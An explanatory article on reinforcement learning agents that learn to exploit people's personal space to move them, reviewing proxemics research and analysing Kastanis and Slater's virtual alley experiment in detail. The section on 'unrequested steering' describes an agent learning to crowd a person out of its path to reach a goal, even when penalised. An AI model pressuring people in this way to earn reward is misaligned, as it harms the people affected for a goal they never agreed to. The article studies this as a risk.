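# Reinforcement learning agents that use personal space to steer people's movement

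## What are personal space and reinforcement learning, and how do they meet?

People keep a certain distance from one another and tend to back away when somebody comes too close. Kastanis and Slater, in *Reinforcement Learning Utilizes Proxemics* (2012), showed that a computer program can learn to exploit this habit. The program controlled a human figure in virtual reality and received a reward whenever the person facing that figure moved towards a certain spot. Nobody had told these people that the spot was the goal, but the program learned to drive them there by making the figure stand too close to them.

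The experiment combined the study of personal space, which began in anthropology and psychology, with reinforcement learning, a way of training computer programs by reward. The two fields had developed separately.

### Personal space and Hall's zones

Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean socially. The anthropologist Edward Hall, in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), gave the field its best-known scheme. He started from the voice. The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from various distances, and the two men noted each point at which the voice shifted on its way from a whisper to a shout. They found eight distances. Hall later decided that four were enough:

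| Zone | Distance | What Hall associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | under 0.46 m | embracing, comforting, wrestling |
| Personal | 0.46 to 1.2 m | talk about personal matters, within reach of an arm |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.7 m | impersonal business, casual gatherings |
| Public | 3.7 to 7.6 m | public occasions and public figures |

Hall worked in feet and set no outer limit on the public zone. Its nearer part ends at 7.6 m (25 feet), which later authors, including Kastanis and Slater, treat as the zone's outer edge. The boundary at 1.2 m matters more for what follows. Up to that distance, two people can touch fingers if both stretch out an arm, and beyond it one person cannot easily get hold of the other. One of Hall's interviewees called this boundary the "limit of domination".

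Personal space is the area around a person that others cannot enter without causing discomfort. McCall (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Proxemics*, equates it with Hall's inner zones and notes that a stranger who enters it unnecessarily is likely to provoke discomfort or anger. Strictly speaking, though, Hall described distances at which people interact, not a territory that each person carries around. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, trace the idea of an invisible boundary around the body to the psychologist Robert Sommer and list the belief in a stable personal space as a misconception. They still accept that people draw back when somebody comes too close for comfort. This dispute doesn't matter for a program designed to move people, because the program relies only on that reaction.

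The distances in the table are rough averages. Hall drew them from healthy, middle-class adults, mainly natives of the northeastern United States. He called them "only a first approximation" and denied that they represented even Americans in general. In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues gave 8,943 people in 42 countries a drawing of two figures and asked how close the other figure could come before a conversation would stop being comfortable. The average answer was 135 cm for a stranger, 92 cm for an acquaintance and 32 cm for someone close. Countries differed significantly on all three. Older people wanted somewhat more room from acquaintances and intimates, and women wanted a few centimetres more than men from strangers and acquaintances. Participants marked these distances on paper, and people may behave differently when somebody actually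 walks up to them. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024) compared two large surveys, one from two years before the pandemic and one from mid-2021, and found that preferred distances had grown by 54% worldwide.

Personal space also depends on the direction of approach. In *An Investigation Into Interpersonal and Peripersonal Spaces of Chinese People*, Yu, Xiong and Lee (2020) had a man and a woman walk slowly towards each of 71 participants from eight directions. Participants said "stop" just before they began to feel uncomfortable. On average, they stopped the walker at 74 cm in front, about 68 cm to either side and 44 cm behind. Female participants kept the man further away than the woman, while male participants kept both at similar distances.

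A circle does not fit such data, and roboticists have tried other shapes. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026), in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, describe an egg with its larger end in front of the person, an ellipse from crowd studies, and a lopsided zone that is narrower on the dominant-hand side. Camara and Fox, in *Modelling Proxemic Zone Shapes from Analytic and Simulated Motion Strategies* (2025), find that many studies favour the egg. However, *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (2020) cites controlled experiments that found a circle with a radius of about 1 m. Nahum and colleagues also report contradictory findings about the space behind a person, where some people want more room because they cannot see who is coming. Most of these shapes assume that the person is standing still, but pedestrians on the move attend to roughly 4.5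 m ahead of them, according to work reviewed in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022).

A designer who programs a robot or virtual figure to treat 1.2 m as everyone's boundary will be wrong about many people. Culture is especially understudied, as none of the 39 robot experiments that Nahum and colleagues examined measured it. A program that learns by trial and error depends less on knowing the right distance in advance, because it can find out where each person starts to back away.

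### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. The agent is this program, not the body or figure that carries out its choices.

Suppose two people stand face to face in a narrow corridor. An agent controls one of them, the walker, while the other, the bystander, does as she likes. On every turn the agent receives the state, a summary of the situation, which here is either a wide gap or a narrow gap between the two people. The agent then chooses an action, either to advance the walker one pace or to wait.

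The bystander has a habit that the agent doesn't know about. If the walker advances across a wide gap, she stays put and the gap becomes narrow. If the walker advances across a narrow gap, she steps back one pace and the gap stays narrow. After each action, the agent receives a reward of 1 if she stepped back and 0 if she did not.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In the corridor, a complete policy specifies one action for a wide gap and one for a narrow gap. At the start, the agent has no reason to prefer any policy. If it only waited, it would keep receiving rewards of zero and never learn that it could do better. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action other than the one that looks best so far. Kastanis and Slater used a common method, in which the agent takes the best-looking action on most turns and a random one on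 the rest.

Exploration alone would not teach the agent to close a wide gap, because that step earns nothing by itself. It pays only on later turns, so the agent has to give some weight to the future. It does this by discounting. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Let γ be 0.5. An agent that keeps advancing across a narrow gap earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. Closing a wide gap earns 0 now and leads to a position worth 2 one turn later, so it is worth 1. With γ at 0 it would be worth nothing, and the agent would have no reason to walk up to anybody.

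The agent cannot do this sum in advance, since it does not know the bystander's habit. Many RL methods instead keep a table with one estimated value for every pair of state and action, and correct the relevant entry after each turn:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. With α at 0.5 and every entry starting at 0, the first retreat raises the value of advancing across a narrow gap to 0.5, the second raises it to 0.875, and further retreats would push it towards 2. After the second retreat, the next step forward across a wide gap brings no reward but leads to a state whose best value is 0.875, so the value of that step rises to about 0.22. Credit for the retreat therefore spreads back to the approach that made it possible.

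The table contains nothing about manners or discomfort, so the agent would fill in the same numbers if the bystander were a crate on wheels that rolled back one pace each time it was pushed.

### The sign of the reward

A person's retreat is easy to measure. A headset already tracks the position of the head, and a robot's cameras can follow a pedestrian, so a designer can have the distance in metres at every moment. Whatever a designer can measure can go into a reward, and it can go in with either sign. In its simplest form the reward is

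r = w × d

where d is how far the person has moved back and w is a weight that the designer picks. In the corridor w was 1. If the designer changes it to −1 and leaves everything else alone, the agent ends up with these values, again with γ at 0.5 and on the assumption that it acts as well as it can on all later turns:

| Situation and action | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap, advance | 2 | −1 |
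| Narrow gap, wait | 1 | 0 |
| Wide gap, advance | 1 | 0 |
| Wide gap, wait | 0.5 | 0 |

With the plus sign, the agent walks up to the bystander and keeps advancing so that she retreats down the corridor, whereas with the minus sign it may approach her but never takes the step that would make her retreat. Both agents have learned how close they can get before she retreats, and the sign in the designer's code determines whether they use this to make her move or to give her space.

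Social navigation, the branch of robotics concerned with moving among people safely and without disturbing them, can use negative rewards to discourage robots from getting too close. In *Learning Proxemic Behavior Using Reinforcement Learning with Cognitive Agents* (2021), for example, a simulated agent learns to approach another agent and receives a penalty if it enters the region where its presence would be uncomfortable.

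A penalty for disturbing people does not guarantee that an agent will be courteous. If the agent can only lose reward, it can do best by standing still, which makes it useless. A designer therefore adds a positive reward for reaching a destination, and the agent's behaviour then depends on the relative sizes of the reward and the penalty. Suppose that the walker earns 10 for reaching a door behind the bystander and loses 1 for every pace she retreats, and that she is five paces from backing out through the door. Ignoring discounting, driving her out brings 10 − 5 = 5, while waiting brings 0, so the agent learns to push her out despite the penalty. If the corridor were wide enough to walk around her, the same reward would favour going around.

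### Scripted, requested and unrequested steering

Steering means acting on a person to change where they move, whether or not they notice. For example, a figure steers someone when it walks up to them and makes them step back. The figure's approach can have very different origins.

Steering is scripted when a designer writes the approach into the program, without any learning. Kastanis and Slater note that earlier studies of proxemics in virtual reality fixed the characters' actions in advance. Such experiments can show that people retreat and how far, which any learning agent would depend on, but not that an agent would discover the retreat or use it.

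A designer requests steering by rewarding the agent for the person's movement and leaving it to work out how to produce that movement. Kastanis and Slater did this in the virtual alley experiment. Until then, researchers had mostly used RL on virtual characters to improve the characters' own movement, such as walking or avoiding obstacles. Kastanis and Slater instead wanted the person to move towards a spot, and the agent found the sequence of actions that brought this about. They had predicted from proxemics that moving close to the person would work, and they described the situation to the agent in terms of Hall's zones. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to steer people when someone wants it to, but it is no evidence that agents start steering people without being asked to.

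Steering is unrequested when nobody asked for the person to move, but the agent learns to move them because doing so helps it earn a reward for something else. Nobody needs to have intended this pressure, and it is not written into the reward. The walker that drives the bystander out through the door is an example, and it would still be one if the designer had forgotten about her and rewarded only arrival at the door.

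That also makes unrequested steering harder to demonstrate. A robot that comes close to people may have failed to learn to avoid them, or may have had no other way through. A convincing demonstration would need a reward that gives the agent no credit when people retreat. It would also need a comparison showing that the trained agent presses towards people who give way, but goes around or waits for people who stand their ground.

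## Why do people back away from a figure they know is not real?

Many people wearing a headset step back when a virtual character comes close, even though they know it cannot touch them. Mel Slater, who ran the alley experiment with Iason Kastanis, has a widely accepted account of why people react to virtual events, but it does not explain why closeness in particular makes them retreat. Psychologists have several competing answers to that question.

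### Presence

Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, divided the feeling of presence in virtual reality into two illusions. Place illusion is the sensation of being in the place the headset depicts. Plausibility is the illusion that the events there are really happening, even though the person knows they are not.

Place illusion comes from exploring a virtual room with the same body movements one would use in a real room. When someone wearing a good headset turns her head, the view turns with it, and when she bends down, she can look under a table. An ordinary screen cannot produce this illusion, because she sees her own desk as soon as she turns her head. Mutlu (2020), in *The virtual and the physical*, compares meeting a figure on a screen to taking part in a theatre play, whereas immersive virtual reality comes closer to an encounter with something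 physical.

Plausibility takes more work from the designer. *A Separate Reality* (Slater et al., 2022) names three conditions for it. The surroundings must respond to what the person does. Some events must refer to her without her prompting them, such as a smile from a passing character. A simulation of real life must also match what she knows about real life. For example, when one virtual man attacked another over football in a bar, some participants complained that football fans would never drink in a bar with that decor. Yet people using a program for treating fear of heights accepted without comment a whale that swam between the buildings.

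Either illusion can occur alone. A video call is plausible because the other person really is talking, but the caller doesn't feel that she is in the room with him, so she has no reason to step back if he leans towards his camera. A headset can make her feel that she is in a street, but if the characters there ignore her, she may treat them as moving scenery. Slater predicts that people will respond as if the scene were real when both illusions occur. Kastanis and Slater relied on this prediction in the alley, where participants could look around naturally and the character waved and called to them.

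Knowing that a figure is not real does not stop people from reacting to it. *A Separate Reality* gives the example of a heavy-looking cube that hangs in the air and suddenly drops. Most people would jump back to save their toes, although they know there is no cube. In their experience, whatever seemed to be falling towards their toes really was falling, so jumping back is the safe thing to do.

This account risks being circular. Researchers often use realistic behaviour as a measure of presence, and presence cannot explain a retreat if the retreat is the only evidence for presence. Better evidence comes from studies that measure the two separately. *A Separate Reality* describes one by Pan and colleagues (2016), in which virtual patients loudly demanded antibiotics although their symptoms suggested a virus. Almost all the trainee doctors gave in. Among the qualified doctors, those who reported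 stronger place illusion and plausibility were less likely to prescribe the drugs. The finding is only a correlation, but it does link the illusions people report to their behaviour.

Some researchers define plausibility differently from Slater. Brübach and colleagues (2022) had 40 people interact with virtual cubes that either obeyed gravity or floated. All but one found the normal cubes more plausible, but this experiment and a larger one only partly supported the idea that a break in plausibility weakens presence. Slater and his co-authors reply that the questionnaire measured whether the cubes seemed to behave realistically. They use plausibility to mean the feeling that events are happening, which people can have even when the events break the laws of physics.

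### Rival explanations of the retreat

If a virtual figure's approach feels like a real person's, people should back away from it for the same reasons they back away from each other, though researchers disagree about what those reasons are.

In their equilibrium theory, Michael Argyle and Janet Dean proposed in 1965 that two people settle on a level of intimacy that suits them. Physical closeness, eye contact and other signs of intimacy, such as smiling, all add to that level. When one of these increases, people reduce another. Strangers in a crowded lift, for example, cannot move apart, so they avoid each other's eyes.

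A simpler explanation is arousal. A close approach makes people tense and alert, and they step back to calm down. But arousal can also be pleasant, so it alone cannot explain why people retreat from a stranger but not from a lover.

People may back away out of fear. Iachini (2015) cites research that treats the space right around the body as a safety barrier, so that people act defensively when something enters it. On this view, people retreat from whatever might hurt them. They may also just want to avoid a bump, as they would if a shopping trolley rolled towards them.

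These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | The figure comes closer | The figure looks at the person | The figure's sex changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | She steps back, looks away, or both | She keeps more distance | Distance changes if closeness to one sex feels more intimate |
| Arousal | She grows tense and moves away if this is unpleasant | She grows more tense | Distance changes if one sex makes her more tense |
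| Fear | She retreats, and sooner if the figure seems dangerous | She keeps more distance if the look seems hostile | She keeps further from the sex that seems more dangerous |
| Collision avoidance | She moves once a bump seems likely | No change | No change if the bodies are the same size |

More than one of them can be true, and most experiments fit several.

### Gaze

Kastanis and Slater cite several studies, including *Personal Space in Virtual Reality* (2006) by Wilcox and colleagues, as evidence that people generally keep socially appropriate distances from virtual characters. Varying the character's gaze can help explain why. In *Equilibrium theory revisited* (2001), Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues put people in a virtual room with a computer-controlled human figure to test whether eye contact and distance trade off as Argyle and Dean had claimed. Later researchers count this study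 among those that found the trade-off in virtual reality.

Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) then ran two more experiments. In one, participants walked up to a virtual person, and in the other the virtual person walked up to them. The researchers varied whether the figure looked at the participant and whether they told the participant that a human or a computer controlled it. Participants kept further from the figure's front than from its back, and they gave more room to computer-controlled figures that met their gaze. When a figure invaded their space, they moved furthest away if they believed a computer controlled it.

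This last result counts against the idea that people back away out of consideration for somebody else, because they would then have retreated less from a figure that no person controlled. Collision avoidance does not explain the difference between front and back, since a body is equally solid on both sides. Equilibrium theory and fear can both explain it, because eyes and hands face forwards.

Gaze is difficult to vary on its own because it also affects plausibility. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* (2022) cites an experiment in which listeners felt a stronger sense of plausibility when the players in a virtual string quartet occasionally looked at them. Another experiment had the same result with virtual refugees who returned participants' glances. People may therefore keep away from a figure that looks at them because the eye contact feels too intimate, or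 because it makes the figure more convincing.

*A Large-Scale Study of Proxemics and Gaze in Groups* (Miller, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2023) tested the trade-off among people interacting with each other. It followed 232 students who met in small groups in virtual reality for about half an hour a week over eight weeks. The headsets recorded the position and direction of each student's head. Among pairs within 3.66 m of each other, those who faced each other directly stood 20 cm further apart than those who faced the same way. That fits equilibrium theory, although students who were looking at the same object may have stood close together just to see it. Yee, Bailenson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Second Life, an online world where people move their characters by keyboard and mouse. Characters that stood closer together were more likely to look away from each other.

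If equilibrium theory is right, an agent that steers people by moving close to them can't rely on them to step back. They can also restore the balance by turning their heads away, which doesn't move them towards the agent's target.

### Human figures and other obstacles

Llobera, Spanlang and colleagues (2010), in *Proxemics with multiple dynamic characters in an immersive virtual environment*, measured participants' skin conductance, which rises as people sweat and so indicates arousal. One or four virtual characters approached each participant to varying distances. Arousal was greater the closer the characters came, and there was some evidence that four had more effect than one. The researchers found no evidence that arousal differed when cylinders approached instead of human figures. They suspected that participants experienced the two quite differently even though they sweated similarly,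 and questionnaires and interviews supported this.

The skin data fit a general arousal account better than equilibrium theory, which concerns intimacy between people and so should not apply to a cylinder. But sweating does not show whether a person will move. In studies of movement, human shape does matter. Nelson, Koilias and colleagues, in *Effects of Speed of a Collocated Virtual Walker and Proximity* (2023), cite an experiment in which people stayed farther from a human-like obstacle than from an inanimate one. A sliding pillar might therefore also make people step back, but perhaps not as far as a human figure would.

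Nelson and colleagues studied how people adjust to a virtual body in their path. They asked 22 participants to walk between two marks 7 m apart and to avoid a virtual man standing halfway. A second virtual man started half a metre ahead of each participant and walked the same way at 0.96, 1.20 or 1.44 m/s. Nobody told participants to follow him, but they averaged 0.73 m/s when he was slow, 0.88 m/s when he walked normally and 0.91 m/s when he was fast. More than half of them overtook the slow walker, and some zigzagged behind him, apparently looking for a way past. Although they could have walked straight through him, they behaved as one would expect of people avoiding a collision.

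The experiment also varied the gap between the two virtual men as one passed the other, from 0.46 to 1.22 m. This gap, called proximity in the paper, made no significant difference to how participants walked. The researchers did not vary how close either man came to the participant, so the result doesn't show that this distance is unimportant.

Collision avoidance does not easily explain another recent finding. In *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, Connolly, Buck and colleagues (2025) had 70 volunteers approach virtual gallery assistants, whose answers came from a language model, and ask them about paintings. Participants walked or teleported, which means pointing at a spot and jumping to it, and stopped wherever they felt comfortable. They stood 152 cm away on average after walking and 131 cm after teleporting, even though they worried more about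 bumping into the assistant when they teleported.

Connolly and colleagues suggest that people misjudge distance when they choose a landing spot from afar. If so, a designer whose tracking system records a gap of 1.3 m cannot assume that the person meant to stand that far away. These distances may also understate how much room people want from a figure that walks up to them. Earlier research they cite found that people keep more distance when somebody approaches them than when they approach somebody else.

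### Male and female figures

If fear drives the retreat, people should generally keep farther from male figures. Yu and colleagues found that women did this when real people walked up to them, but men did not. The evidence from virtual reality is less clear. Connolly and colleagues' gallery assistants were all female, so fear of men cannot explain why women stood 154 cm from them while men stood 136 cm away.

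The effect of sex on the distance between two people also varies between studies. In Miller and colleagues' virtual classrooms, two men stood closest together, at 1.33 m, followed by two women at 1.42 m and all other pairs at 1.53 m. Yee and colleagues had found the opposite for same-sex pairs in Second Life, where men stood further apart than women. Kastanis and Slater noticed in trial runs that the sex of both the participant and the character affected distance, so they recruited only women.

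Other signs of menace have sometimes made people keep their distance. Miller and colleagues cite research in which people gave angry characters more room than happy ones. Nelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants took a longer path around a zombie than around an ordinary human figure. But Connolly and colleagues describe a different study in which people went closer to a zombie, apparently out of curiosity. An agent that used a frightening body to push people away might attract some of them instead.

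### Differences between people

In Miller and colleagues' classroom study, a typical pair stood 1.44 m apart at the start. Some pairs consistently stood farther apart than others over the weeks, with distances of 1.15 m for pairs one standard deviation below the typical pair and 1.80 m for those one above. Distances varied more between sessions, with a corresponding range of 1.02 to 2.04 m. In the second of the two courses, students stood farther apart in virtual spaces with wide views (1.53 m) than in confined ones (1.24 m).

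People also differ in what they think a character is doing. *A Separate Reality* describes a pilot study in which 20 participants attended a virtual rock concert. About half perceived things that nobody had programmed, and some women felt that men in the audience were ogling them. Apart from brief chance glances, no character was looking at anybody. One participant may therefore feel threatened by a figure that another barely notices, even though the figure runs on the same code for both.

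Expertise can weaken the illusion, because an expert spots mistakes that others miss. In *Inducing and measuring identity levels in professional rugby players*, the median plausibility score was around 70, and professionals scored about 19 points lower than aspiring professionals. But participants with more virtual reality experience scored higher, so familiarity with headsets does not necessarily make people harder to convince.

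An agent that learns from scratch with each person can adapt to some of these differences, but it cannot use closeness alone to move a person who stays put at every distance the designer allows.

### Does the reaction fade?

People often react less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. They seem likely to habituate to virtual characters, which never bump into anyone. Therapists rely on a similar process. *A Separate Reality* outlines a treatment for fear of crowds in which the patient meets one virtual person, then two, then four, and so on until she can control her anxiety in a large crowd. An agent that repeatedly walked up to someone might unintentionally have the same effect.

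The illusions behind the reaction seem to hold up fairly well over repeated visits. In *Virtual mortality and near-death experience after a prolonged exposure* (2018), participants entered a virtual world several times and reported strong place illusion and plausibility throughout, which suggests that presence is not just the novelty of a first visit. The study does not show whether people would still step back from a character on the tenth approach.

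Distances between students in Miller and colleagues' classrooms grew by about 7% a week, from 1.44 m to 2.31 m. The students still kept their distance from one another, but the researchers doubt that they had become more sensitive to intrusion. Most of the time, the software played voices equally loudly at any distance, so nobody had to stand close to hear. The students were also interacting with classmates rather than with characters that a program moved towards them. None of this tests whether people keep retreating when the same virtual figure approaches them repeatedly, which an agent would need them to do.

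If the reaction fades, it may do so suddenly. Slater and his co-authors argue that place illusion tends to return after an interruption, because the view still follows the head, whereas plausibility does not return once it has failed. People who realise that a character is unaware of them lose interest and move on. Slater's group concedes that there is little evidence for this so far. A learning agent has one advantage over a fixed script, because it chooses each action according to where the person is, so the character does respond to her. But an agent that finds one effective action will tend to repeat it, which is risky. In an earlier experiment with a fire in a virtual bar, Slater's group used its best graphics to date but got some of its lowest presence scores, which it traced to one character's repetitive movements.

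## How did a virtual character learn to drive people down an alley?

Most experiments on presence change something in a virtual scene and then check whether people respond as if it were real. Slater (2012), in *Inverse Presence*, suggested that a designer could instead assume the realistic response and use it to get people to do something nobody had asked them to do. For example, a smiling character would probably make someone smile. In the alley, the task was to make someone back away for 27 m.

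### The alley

Kastanis and Slater recruited 30 women, with a mean age of 26, around a university campus in Barcelona and paid them €5 each. Each woman put on a headset with a wide field of view and saw an alleyway with a man facing her 10 m away. The target was 27 m behind her.

She moved through the alley by leaning, while her feet stayed in one place on the laboratory floor. Leaning forwards took her towards the man, leaning backwards took her away from him, and standing upright stopped her. She could turn her head to look around, but she could not step aside. Before she met the man, she practised by going to particular places to look at posters and paintings on the walls, until she could get where she wanted and stand still there.

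The researchers then told her that there would be another person in the environment and that she should "move freely in order to feel comfortable". This invited her to back away from anyone who bothered her, though it didn't reveal the target. On a real street, a woman might hold her ground when a stranger crowds her, or ask him what he wants, but in the alley she had permission to retreat and nothing else to do.

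She and the character could not pass each other. If they tried, both stayed where they were. The run ended when she reached the target or after seven minutes. Kastanis and Slater chose that limit after several pilot studies, partly so that nobody had to stay in the headset for uncomfortably long.

They assigned the women arbitrarily to three groups of ten. In the Intimate group, a learning agent controlled the character and could bring it within 0.38 m of the participant. In the Social group, a learning agent could bring it no closer than 1.2 m. In the Random group, the character could again come within 0.38 m, but the computer picked its actions at random.

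### States, actions and rewards

The agent's state contained only the distance between the character and the participant, sorted into four bands taken from Hall's zones: under 1.2 m, 1.2 to 3.7 m, 3.7 to 7.6 m, and anything further. The nearest band combined Hall's intimate and personal zones. The agent had no information about where in the alley the participant was, how far she still had to go, or what she had just done.

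In every band the agent could choose among the same six actions:

| Action | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Walk forward 1 m | 0.8 s |
| Walk forward 2 m | 1.5 s |
| Look behind and walk back 1 m | 1.8 s |
| Look behind and walk back 2 m | 3.2 s |
| Stand idle | 4.2 s |
| Wave and call out | 3.7 s |

After each action the character stood and fidgeted for about 2.4 seconds to give the participant time to respond. When it waved, a recorded voice called "Come here!" or something similar in Catalan, Spanish or English, whichever she had chosen beforehand. Kastanis and Slater added the wave after pilot runs with only walking and standing. They found that once the character was too far away, the participant's behaviour no longer depended on the agent's choices, and they wanted a way to get her attention back. They did not program the character to make eye contact, so it happened only by chance.

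The reward depended on what the participant did during the action and the pause after it. If she moved towards the target, the agent received 1 plus the distance in metres. Otherwise it received −1. The agent therefore received 1.5 if she retreated half a metre towards the target, and −1 whether she stood still or walked three metres towards the character.

The computer could calculate this from her position without human judgement. This was a practical advance on an earlier project by Friedman and Gillies, which had used reinforcement learning to teach virtual characters body language but relied on the user to give the rewards.

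The Intimate agent's table of values had 24 entries, one for each combination of four bands and six actions. The Social agent's table had 18, because its character could never enter the nearest band. The agent began without any training data and learned from scratch with each woman.

### Q(λ), step by step

The agent learned using Q(λ). Like the method in the corridor example, Q(λ) corrects the table entry for the action just taken, but it also corrects the entries for actions taken shortly before. To do this, it gives every entry a number called an eligibility trace, which is high if the agent has just used that entry and falls with each turn. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook Kastanis and Slater cite for the method, Sutton and Barto describe the trace as a temporary record that makes an entry eligible for credit or blame.

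Kastanis and Slater chose these settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate α | 0.2 | How far one turn shifts a value |
| Discount factor γ | 0.15 | How much later rewards count |
| Trace decay λ | 0.7 | Together with γ, how fast traces fade |
| Exploration rate ε | 0.15 | How often the agent picks at random |

Each turn then goes as follows.

1. On 85% of turns the agent picks the action with the highest value in the current band. On the other 15% it picks any of the six at random.
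2. The character carries out the action and pauses. The computer works out the reward and the new distance band.
3. The agent calculates the error δ, the gap between what it got and what it expected: δ = reward + γ × best value in the new band − old value of the action.
4. It adds 1 to the trace of the entry it has just used.
5. It changes every entry in the table by α × δ × that entry's trace.
6. It multiplies every trace by γλ, which is 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105.

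Suppose that all values and traces start at 0. The participant is more than 7.6 m away and the agent chooses to wave. She comes to less than 1.2 m from the character. Because she has moved away from the target, the reward is −1. All values in the table are still 0, so δ is also −1, and the value of waving falls by 0.2 × 1 × 1 to −0.2. The trace for waving then fades from 1 to 0.105.

Next the agent makes the character walk forward, and the participant retreats 0.8 m. The reward and δ are both 1.8. The value of walking forward at close range rises by 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. The value of the wave rises through its trace by 0.2 × 1.8 × 0.105, or about 0.04.

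| | Value of waving, beyond 7.6 m | Value of walking forward, under 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After the wave | −0.2 | 0 |
| After the retreat | −0.16 | 0.36 |

Walking forward now has the highest value in the nearest band, so the agent will repeat it there on most turns. The wave's value has recovered about a fifth of what it lost.

This example overstates the wave's usual gain, because few people would cover more than six metres in a single turn. If the character had needed one more action to close the gap, the wave's trace would have shrunk to about 0.011 by the time of the retreat, and its gain would have been 0.004. The extra action would also have earned −1, which would have lowered the wave's value by another 0.02. With these settings, an action gets very little credit for a reward that comes more than one action later.

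There are several versions of Q(λ), and Kastanis and Slater do not specify which they used. In Chris Watkins's version, the agent sets all earlier traces to zero whenever it explores, because a reward that follows a random action is weak evidence about the value of the policy that looks best so far. Jing Peng's version treats exploratory actions like any others. Sutton and Barto also mention a third option, which is Watkins's version without resetting the traces. The wave in the example would gain its 0.04 even under Watkins's rule, because all six actions in the nearest band still had a value of 0, and Sutton and Barto (2015), in a draft of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, do not count a tied choice as exploration. If another action had already looked better, the wave would have gained nothing. Because the traces fade so quickly, the choice of version probably made little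 difference in the alley.

The way the reward interacts with the table's initial zeros matters more. An action that fails drops below 0, so every untried action in that band then has a higher value. The agent therefore works through the alternatives quickly, even on turns when it isn't exploring. Any retreat, however small, earns a reward of more than 1, which moves the action that produced it to the top. At close range, the agent could in principle learn within half a dozen attempts that walking forward works, and keep doing it from then on.

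### Did the agent sacrifice reward by waving?

When the participant was in the farthest band, waving moved her more than any other action, and it moved her towards the character. Kastanis and Slater write that this generates a large negative reward, and they conclude that the agent learned to give up short-term reward for more in the long term.

Kastanis and Slater's own reward rule does not support this. The agent receives −1 when the participant moves in the wrong direction, however far she moves, and also when the character stands idle and she stands still. Waving at her therefore brings no larger a penalty than any other action that fails to drive her back. The agent would lose reward by waving only if some other action had tended to make people retreat even from that far away, and Kastanis and Slater do not argue that any did.

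Waving could still have been a good choice for the agent. Suppose that the participant retreats 0.8 m every time the character approaches at close range, and that the character stays close. Staying there is worth 1.8 + 0.15 × 1.8 + …, or about 2.1. A wave that brings the participant straight into that range is worth −1 + 0.15 × 2.1, or about −0.7. Staying far away and earning −1 on every turn is worth about −1.2. Waving is therefore worth about 0.5 more, even though both options earn the same immediate reward of −1.

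The agent was very short-sighted because its discount factor of 0.15 reduced a reward two actions away to about 2% of its face value. The 0.5 penalty is also the largest that would still let such an agent learn to wave people closer. If the penalty had really grown with distance, so that drawing someone six metres closer gave a reward of −7, the agent should have learned never to wave at people who responded to it.

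Another difficulty is that the evidence concerns the participants' movements, not the agent's choices. Kastanis and Slater report the average reaction to each action in the farthest band, but not a table of learned values or how often the agent chose each action in each band as the run went on. Slater writes on his blog that the character acted at random at first and then "converged on the right behaviours", which were to get the person close and then advance on her. The reward favours that policy, but the published results don't confirm that the agent learned it.

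### How many reached the target, and how fast

| | Intimate | Social | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| First arrival | just over 40 s | just over 100 s | not given |
| Half the group there | just over 60 s | after 340 s | never |
| Fitted mean time | 164 s | 444 s | not given |

Afterwards, only three of the 20 women in the Intimate and Social groups had worked out what the agent was trying to achieve. One woman in the Random group reached the target, so Slater's later statement that random actions "didn't work at all" is a slight exaggeration.

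Five women in the two learning groups had not arrived when the seven minutes ran out, so they had no finishing time. Kastanis and Slater fitted a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow times, to each group using a method that allows for unfinished runs. The fitted mean estimates how long people would take on average if the experiment had no time limit, which is why the Social group's mean can be 444 seconds when no run lasted longer than 420.

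A few very slow runs can greatly increase such a mean. The same curves imply medians of about 109 seconds for the Intimate group and 344 for the Social group. The Social median agrees with the data, but half of the Intimate group had arrived by just over 60 seconds, so that curve fits the middle of the group poorly. Kastanis and Slater's tests did not reject either curve (P = 0.49 and 0.07), but with ten people per group, such tests often fail to detect a poor fit.

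Kastanis and Slater compared the speed of the two learning groups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap at any moment between the percentages of each group that have arrived. A gap at least this wide would occur about 3% of the time if the permitted distance made no difference (P = 0.03).

The P-value of 0.03 looks slightly too favourable. With ten people in each group, the gap can only be a multiple of 10 percentage points. The exact P-value is 0.052 for a gap of 60 points and 0.012 for a gap of 70, and no gap gives 0.03. The figure probably comes from a common approximation designed for larger samples, which gives 0.03 for a gap of 60 points. The fitted curves are better evidence of a real difference in speed. The 95% confidence intervals for the median are about 60 to 190 seconds for the Intimate group and about 210 to 570 seconds for the Social group, so they do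 not overlap.

Kastanis and Slater did not test the numbers of women who arrived, and their Kolmogorov-Smirnov test left out the Random group altogether. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, fills the gap:

| Comparison | Arrivals | P (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate and Random | 9 and 1 | 0.001 |
| Social and Random | 6 and 1 | 0.06 |
| Intimate and Social | 9 and 6 | 0.30 |

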